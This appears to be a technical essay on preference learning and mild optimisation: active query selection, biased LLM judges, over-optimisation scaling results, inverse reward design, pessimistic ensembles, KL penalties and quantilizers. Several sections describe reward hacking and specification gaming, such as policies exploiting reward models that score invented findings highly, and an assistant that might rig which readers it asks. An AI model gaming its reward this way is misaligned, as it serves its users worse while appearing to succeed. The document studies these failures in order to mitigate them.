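In Zhao and Jun's simulations, an active method called uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection. They built 100 comparisons, 60 with large gaps and 40 harder ones with small gaps. The hard comparisons all varied along the same direction in the feature space. Uncertainty sampling asked nearly all its questions about them and learned very little about the other 60. After 10,048 labels and again after 20,000, it had confidently settled the smallest share of the comparisons of any method, while Zhao and Jun's planned algorithm had settled the largest.

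People's answers are also least reliable on near-ties, as in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study. The Bradley-Terry formula accounts for some of this unreliability, but not for a reader who gets tired or starts choosing whichever report is on the left because the two seem equally good. A selector that favors near-ties collects more of these unreliable answers than random sampling would.

A more basic problem arises when the reader's choices form a loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The fitted ranking then depends on which pairs the developers ask about most often. Random selection at least favors no pair, but an active method chooses pairs based on earlier answers, so a few accidents at the start can affect the final ranking. Developers can check for such problems cheaply by reserving some of the budget for randomly chosen comparisons and testing the reward model on them.

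### Human answers and AI answers

Another way to save money is to use a language model as the judge. AI judges cost far less than people but have their own biases, such as favoring a certain style or whichever answer comes first.

Developers can compare an AI judge with people on a sample of questions and correct for the average difference. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how active selection can undo this correction. Suppose the judge chooses thorough reports 10 percentage points too often on technical topics and 10 points too rarely on others. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel, so the measured correction is zero. If active selection then draws 80% of the comparisons from technical topics, the average error is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points in favour of thorough reports.

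Du and colleagues therefore estimate people's preferences and the judge's bias together. Some comparisons can't separate the two. If the thorough report is also the one with more headings in every pair, the judge's choices can't show whether people like thoroughness or the judge likes headings. With one preference and one bias to estimate, the useful information that remains is

A − C²/D

Here A is the information about the preference that the labels would contain if the bias were already known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much they overlap. The method selects comparisons that keep this remainder large, and gives more weight to the parts of the preference that most affect the trained policy's behavior.

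The formula also shows how to divide a budget between human and AI labels. Suppose human labels cost $1 each and AI labels $0.05, every label contains one unit of information, and the developers have $100. They know which comparisons the bias affects, but not how strong it is.

| Purchase | Useful information if the bias affects every comparison | Useful information if it affects half of them |
|---|---|---|
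| 100 human labels | 100 | 100 |
| 50 human labels and 1,000 AI labels | 50 | 550 |
| 2,000 AI labels | 0 | 1,000 |

In the mixed purchase, A = 1,050. When the bias affects half the comparisons, C = D = 500, so the remainder is 1,050 − 500 = 550. When it affects all of them, C = D = 1,000, so the 1,000 AI labels add nothing and only the 50 units from people remain.

The developers would need some human labels even if half the comparisons were free of bias, the case in which the last row seems to favour buying none. They could only find out which half by comparing the judge's answers with people's. Du and colleagues learn the form of the bias from earlier questions that both people and the judge had answered, and prove that errors in learning it can make their method worse than a simpler one.

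Tests of the method used Chatbot Arena data, 17 AI judges, 15 ways of setting the budget and 15 random divisions of the data. On average, the method reduced a proxy for the trained policy's regret by 29.1% compared with one that estimated the bias in the same way but ignored the overlap between preference and bias when choosing comparisons. It also predicted held-out human choices better. The two methods differed only in how they chose comparisons, so the gain came from that choice. The improvement tended to be larger when preference and bias overlapped more.

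### Answers that go out of date

Krueger and colleagues' agent eventually stops asking because the preference it is learning never changes. If the reader's preference changes, old answers become less useful and the assistant has to keep asking.

Suppose that right after an answer the assistant serves her perfectly, and that its loss then grows by k with each report until it asks again. If it asks every n reports, its average loss per report, including the query cost, is about

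c/n + kn/2

Asking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal:

n = √(2c/k)

With c = 2 and k = 0.01, the best interval is √400 = 20 reports, and the average loss is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Asking every 10 or every 40 reports would raise the loss to 0.25, so the assistant doesn't need to know c or k very precisely. The best interval grows with the square root of c, so if c were four times as large, the assistant should ask half as often.

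These numbers are illustrative, and real losses don't keep growing at a constant rate forever. If relying on even a very old answer never lost the reader more than 0.15 per report, the assistant should stop asking, because the best schedule of questions loses her 0.2. The assistant can also wait longer between questions when she strongly prefers one option. If she values thorough reports 1 point above short ones and that gap changes by at most 0.01 per report, her favourite can't change for 100 reports, so asking before then would be unnecessary. The assistant has to estimate how fast her preferences change using the methods for tracking changing preferences.

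### Whose answers to buy

Developers usually have a limited budget and must choose whom to ask. An expert who is right 90% of the time might charge $10 per question, while less experienced evaluators who are right 70% of the time charge $1 each. If the evaluators make mistakes independently, a majority vote of nine is also right about 90% of the time and costs $9. But if they all miss the same hidden gap in a report, a vote of ninety will miss it too, and the expert is worth the higher price. Asking an AI judge the same question ninety times is closer to the second case, because its answers tend to share the same mistakes.

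An assistant that chooses whom to ask could also favour readers who will request easy reports, much as the child in Armstrong and colleagues' example chose which parent to consult. Calculating the value of information avoids this only if the learning process is unriggable.

Suppose the assistant serves many readers, an answer from any of them would improve her own reports by 0.2 each, and each question carries a penalty of 2. An answer from someone who will receive 1,000 reports is worth 200. An answer from someone who will receive 5 is worth 1, so by this calculation the assistant should never ask her. This does no harm if the two readers have similar tastes, because the first reader's answer helps both. If their tastes differ, the reward model will apply the frequent reader's preferences to the occasional reader, and the assistant will never get an answer from her that could reveal the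 mistake. Developers can find out whether they have this problem by having the assistant ask a few occasional readers at random, even though the penalty for each question exceeds its direct benefit.

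## How strongly to optimise a preference that remains uncertain

An assistant that chooses its questions well will still have to write reports before it has all the answers. Uncertainty about its target isn't enough to make an agent optimise only mildly, though the commenter on the 2022 project list wondered whether poor access to the target would have that effect.

### Why uncertainty alone doesn't produce caution

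Suppose the assistant considers several reward functions Rᵢ and gives each a probability Pᵢ. If it can't learn anything more before it acts, the expected reward of an action a is

Σ Pᵢ · Rᵢ(a) = R̄(a)

The average R̄ is itself an ordinary reward function, so an agent that maximises expected reward optimises R̄ exactly as it would if it were certain that R̄ was the true reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues reject this approach in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) because it ignores the uncertainty they had estimated.

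Suppose an assistant has finished a report and can either send it straight to the user's client (option A) or leave it for the user to check first (option B). If it chooses A, there is a 0.9 probability that the user will be glad of the time saved, an outcome worth 10 to her, and a 0.1 probability that she will strongly object, an outcome worth −40. Option B is certain to be worth 2.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
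|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 | 2 | A |
| Median outcome | 10 | 2 | A |
| Expected value minus half a standard deviation | 5 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5 | 2 | B |
| Worst case | −40 | 2 | B |

An agent that maximises expected value will wait if it can learn more before acting. If it could ask the reader first, it would send the report if she agreed and leave it for her otherwise, for an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. Waiting for her answer is worth up to 4.2. If nobody can answer, the agent sends the report.

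Aversion to bad outcomes also favours B, but it needs a justification. If −40 already includes how much the reader would mind, also penalising the risk counts the harm twice. A proposal discussed in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought avoids this double counting by giving AI systems diminishing marginal utility, so that each further gain adds less utility than the last. Such a system avoids large gambles while still maximising expected utility.

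A third reason for caution is that the probabilities may be wrong. If the chance of an objection is p, option A is worth 10 − 50p, which falls below B's value of 2 once p exceeds 0.16. An assistant that puts p at 0.1 but could easily be mistaken has a reason to choose B. Averaging over possible values of p would only produce another expected value to maximise, so accounting for this kind of distrust requires a different decision rule.

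### Selection error

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to overestimate that option's value, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to have a positive error. Suppose an assistant is choosing among ten reports that are all worth 5 to the reader, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 6.5 on average, although the chosen report is worth only 5.

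If the reports also differ in true value, with the same standard deviation of 1, half of the winner's apparent lead is error on average. The winner among ten reports appears 2.2 better than a typical report and is actually 1.1 better. The winner among a thousand appears 4.6 better and is actually 2.3 better. The overestimate grows with the number of reports, but so does the winner's true value, so here the assistant should still pick the highest estimate.

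An agent that knows how large its errors are can correct for them. An estimated lead of 3 with an error of 2 shrinks to 0.6, and a lead of 1 with an error of 0.5 shrinks to 0.8, so the second option is better. The correction produces a more accurate average rather than adding caution, and it depends on the agent having the right model of its errors.

Rare, large errors do far more damage. Suppose the assistant judges all but one in a thousand reports perfectly, and the exception contains an invented finding that makes it look worth 10 when it is worth −10. The other reports are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

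| Number of reports to choose from | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Average true value of the one chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.42 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1.69 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −5.13 |

The apparent value rises all the way down the table. *Over-optimisation* means raising the reward model's score until the target preference is served worse.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

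Researchers can't observe a person's true preference directly, so they usually substitute a large reward model and call its score the gold reward. They train a smaller proxy model on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then train a policy to maximise the proxy's score.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton established this method in 2022. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. When they picked the best of n samples, the gain in gold reward followed the formula

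d · (a − b·d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when the divergence is 4 and has disappeared when it reaches 16. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimisation also deteriorates at high divergence, sometimes before the model has completed one pass through its training data. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises evidence that larger proxy models reach higher gold scores, and that a policy with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion when trained directly on comparisons. Policy size made little difference in Gao's experiments, but they covered only two sizes.

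These studies left open how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each possible response as having a true value drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The learner has M comparisons, a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one request, and the policy may diverge from its starting point by at most K. The average gain over the original policy is then at most

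σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit on K arises because a policy that shifts its choices only slightly can't concentrate on the rare best responses. The limit on data comes from counting the responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log N). The comparisons give no information about the remaining responses, so choosing one of them brings no gain on average.

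With 1,000 relevant comparisons (pM = 1,000), log(1 + 2pM) is about 7.6, and divergence beyond that can't raise the limit above 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful divergence to 9.9 but the limit by only 14%, to 4.45σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and collected up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results and held with noisy labels and two methods of optimising the policy. The theory behind it explains the levelling off better than the decline, because extra divergence does no harm in the case they construct to match the bound. A decline requires errors like the invented findings, which look better than anything genuine.

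Using a gold model in place of a person can also make the results look better than they are. If the gold model and the proxy both give high scores to confident nonsense, the results will include that nonsense as a success.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what she wants in the situations she had in mind. In their example, a robot should reach a target while keeping off the grass. The designer tests it in a world of dirt and grass and never thinks about lava, so her reward function gives no useful information about lava.

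The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be a possible set of true weights on the terrain types, w̃ the weights she wrote, and φ̃ the amount of each terrain that a robot following w̃ would cross in training. Then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · e^(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here β measures how good she is at designing rewards, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written. The training world has no lava, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z(w), and her choice of reward leaves every lava weight as likely as it was before.

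Suppose −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely weights for lava. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives across lava whenever that is the shorter way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from P(w | w̃) and choose the path with the best result under the worst weights in the sample. In their simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava sensor and received only raw measurements, though it did worse when the designer based her reward on the output of a terrain classifier.

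The worst-case rule also needs a reference point. Suppose two candidate reward functions give action 1 the scores 10 and 4, and action 2 the scores 8 and 5. The worst scores are 4 and 5, so the rule picks action 2. If we measure scores relative to action 1, then action 1 scores 0 under both candidates and action 2 scores −2 and 1, so the rule picks action 1. Each candidate still ranks the actions as before. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so they can't determine which reference point is right. In the lava world, measuring rewards relative to typical behaviour in training worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because the training and test worlds were so similar.

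The method fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. It also assumes that the designer's mistakes follow a simple random pattern, which would not be true of a designer with a systematic blind spot.

### Pessimism and ensembles

A pessimistic learner lowers the score of each output by an amount that depends on how uncertain the score is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to picking the best of n responses, using the score

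r̂(x, y) − λ · α(x, y)

where r̂ is the reward model's estimate, α its uncertainty and λ the strength of the penalty. If a familiar format scores 6 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and an unusual one scores 8 with an uncertainty of 4, then with λ = 1 the familiar format wins by 5.5 to 4.

Suppose every estimate really is within α of the true value r. Let y be the output that the pessimist picks and y* the best one. Then

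r(y) ≥ r̂(y) − α(y) ≥ r̂(y*) − α(y*) ≥ r(y*) − 2α(y*)

The pessimist therefore loses at most twice α(y*), the uncertainty about the best output, however wrong the model is about everything else. So pessimism works when the training data include something close to the best output, but when they contain nothing like it, α(y*) is large and the bound is too loose to guarantee much.

How strongly to optimise depends on α, which developers commonly estimate by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments in which combining such models conservatively, for instance by taking the lowest score, substantially reduced over-optimisation, especially when the labels were noisy. Models that were pretrained separately worked better than models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained network.

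Even the more diverse ensembles made some mistakes in common. If each model's error has standard deviation s, and any two errors have correlation c, the error of the average of m models is

s · √(c + (1 − c)/m)

With s = 1 and c = 0.5, five models reduce the error from 1 to 0.77, and a hundred reduce it only to 0.71. Disagreement between the models doesn't measure the error they share. If five reward models all give 8 to a report with convincing false citations, the lowest score is 8 and the measured uncertainty is 0.

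The benefits of pessimism in one stage of training may not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examined reasoning models trained first on fixed data and then on their own outputs. A stronger penalty in the first stage increased reward hacking in the second when the policy moved into outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, even though the penalty is meant to make the second stage safer by keeping the policy close to its reference. The reward model was an ensemble of three networks with 1.7 billion parameters each, so the finding may not apply to much larger systems.

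### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

The KL penalty in standard RLHF requires no estimate of uncertainty. It assumes that the starting policy π₀ behaves acceptably and that the reward model is more reliable on the kind of output π₀ produces than on other output. From here on, λ again stands for the weight of the KL penalty.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) shows that when the reward is either 0 or 1, the optimal policy under the penalty never produces anything that π₀ could not, and makes no output more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as it was under π₀. With λ = 1, that factor is about 2.7. But *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a typical λ in training with automatically checked answers, which makes the factor e^25, or about 72 billion. With that λ, an output with a one-in-a-million chance under π₀ would become almost certain if it were the only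 one rewarded.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that in their experiments a KL penalty had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. The penalty limited how far the policy moved from the initial policy but didn't increase the gold reward it achieved at a given distance.

The penalty for departing from the reference model can also fail to prevent a harmful change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers usually give the reward at the end of a response but apply the penalty to every token. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses a model that is rewarded when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. Changing the whole line of reasoning would incur a penalty at every step, so training favours changing only the last few tokens. The model can then collapse onto one answer, right or wrong, while most of its text stays close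 to the reference.

A fixed reference may also be too restrictive. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a fixed penalty with one that weakened over time and with a method that periodically replaced the reference with the current policy. Judged by gold reward, the weakening penalty did better than the fixed one, and replacing the reference did best. However, each replacement lets the policy move further from the original reference. If an output can become ten times as likely in one period, it can become a thousand times as likely after three, much as risk can build up in recursive quantilizers.

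### Quantilizers

A quantilizer directly limits how much any action's probability can change. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in 2015. People supply a trusted probability distribution D over actions, such as those a careful person might take. The agent ranks these actions by estimated reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by their probability under D. With q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximiser over the actions that have nonzero probability under D.

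Suppose each action a has a hidden cost C(a) ≥ 0 that the estimate leaves out, and that its average under D is at most k. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks a. It never picks an action more than 1/q times as often as D does, so

Σ Q(a) · C(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) · C(a) ≤ k/q

A quantilizer that uses the top 10% therefore has an average hidden cost at most 10 times that of D, according to *New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary of Taylor's work. With the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

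For the reader of reports, D could be the range of reports that a conscientious human writer would produce. Suppose the reports' estimated values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their average hidden cost is 0.05.

| Fraction used (q) | Average estimated value | Largest possible hidden cost (k/q) | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
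| 10% | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

Taylor also proved that no other method has a better guarantee under these assumptions. An opponent who can place the hidden costs anywhere, provided that their average under D is at most k, will put them all on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is 1/q, the damage is k/q. Within this limit, the agent does best by multiplying the probabilities of the top-scoring actions by 1/q and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

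According to the 2022 comment, mild optimisation might emerge if an agent treated its unknown preference as an opponent's moves in a game. Under Taylor's assumptions it does, but not if the agent merely averages over its uncertainty.

The KL penalty protects less against rare disasters than a quantilizer does, because it limits an average over outputs. A policy can raise the probability of a catastrophic output from one in a million to 10% with a divergence of 1.06 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence samples from the top 35% of D, which keeps the probability of that output to at most 3 in a million.

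Choosing the best of n samples from D is easy and has a similar property. An output can be chosen only if it is drawn, so it becomes at most n times as likely as it was under D. The method helps when a system can generate and score complete outputs. According to the Forethought discussion, how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

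The guarantee also depends heavily on D. If ordinary actions in D often have very good or very bad results, limiting how far the agent departs from them gives little protection. Repeated choices weaken the bound too. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence 10 billion times as likely as under D, whereas picking once from the top 10% of whole plans can make it only 10 times as likely. For this reason, MIRI lists repeated games among the weaknesses it leaves to further research.

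*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the estimate leaves out benefits as well as costs. For example, a careful writer might include warnings that the reward model ignores, and selecting for high scores could remove them. If an action's hidden benefit can be as large as b, the guarantee falls by a further b · (1 − q)/q. With q = 0.1 and b = 1, that is 9 points, far more than the 1.25 in the table. With no limit on hidden benefits or costs, only exact imitation of D has any guarantee. If hidden costs are limited and hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or full optimisation.

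Carey then tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks, with human players supplying the trusted behaviour:

| Task | Reward the agent was given | What the full optimiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | distance to the right | stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | somewhat worse |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | forward lean | leaned forward and fell over | much better with q = 0.01, about the same with larger q |
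| Play video pinball without trapping the ball | game score | trapped the ball between two bumpers | somewhat worse |

Quantilizers did better on the true goal than the optimiser in all three tasks. Carey writes in the abstract that they outperformed the baselines, but simple imitation beat them in two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theory offered a guarantee. The agents had to learn from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated the quantilizers in the theorem.

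### What caution costs

A cautious agent gives up good outcomes along with bad ones. The robot that avoids lava because it might be worth −10 would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Economists raise a similar objection to worst-case rules, which let the worst outcome determine the choice, however unlikely it is. Someone who followed such a rule consistently would never invest money or drive a car. *Quantile Maximization* proposes judging each option by a chosen point in its range of outcomes, with the worst case as one extreme. In the example of the unchecked report, the agent sends the report if the chosen point is above the lowest 10% of outcomes and leaves it if the point is below, so its behaviour depends on which point somebody chooses.

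Penalties have a drawback even when they work as intended. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that once training with a KL penalty is near its optimum, making bad outputs rarer must lower the average return, with the penalty included, because otherwise training would already have made them rarer.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compared a risk-averse planner with an ordinary one in a small grid world, where a robot learned the true reward by asking questions. While the reward was still uncertain, the risk-averse planner earned less, but its results varied less. Once the robot had learned the true reward, both planners performed optimally.

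Being conservative can cause harm if the baseline is bad. *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* criticises formulas meant to stop an agent from moving too far from a baseline, for not distinguishing good changes from bad ones. An AI surgeon that tried to keep patients' pain after surgery at the usual level might hurt those who were recovering unusually well. The essay proposes that the agent observe what normally happens around people to learn which side effects they accept, and predicts that the first agents built this way will be far too conservative.

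Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how likely the assistant's model is to be wrong. Suppose the assistant decides 100 times whether to send a report unchecked, and the reader forms a separate opinion each time. If the chance of an objection is 10%, as the assistant believes, sending every report is worth 500 on average and leaving them all for her is worth 200, so caution is worse by 300. If the chance is really 20%, sending them all is worth 0, so caution is better by 200. If these are the only two possibilities, always leaving the reports is better on average when the assistant's estimate is more than 60% likely to be wrong.

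Ignoring the burden of the questions, asking her each time would do better than both policies at either probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect the key use of their method's uncertainty to be asking the designer follow-up questions, since an answer can reveal whether the unfamiliar terrain is lava or gold.
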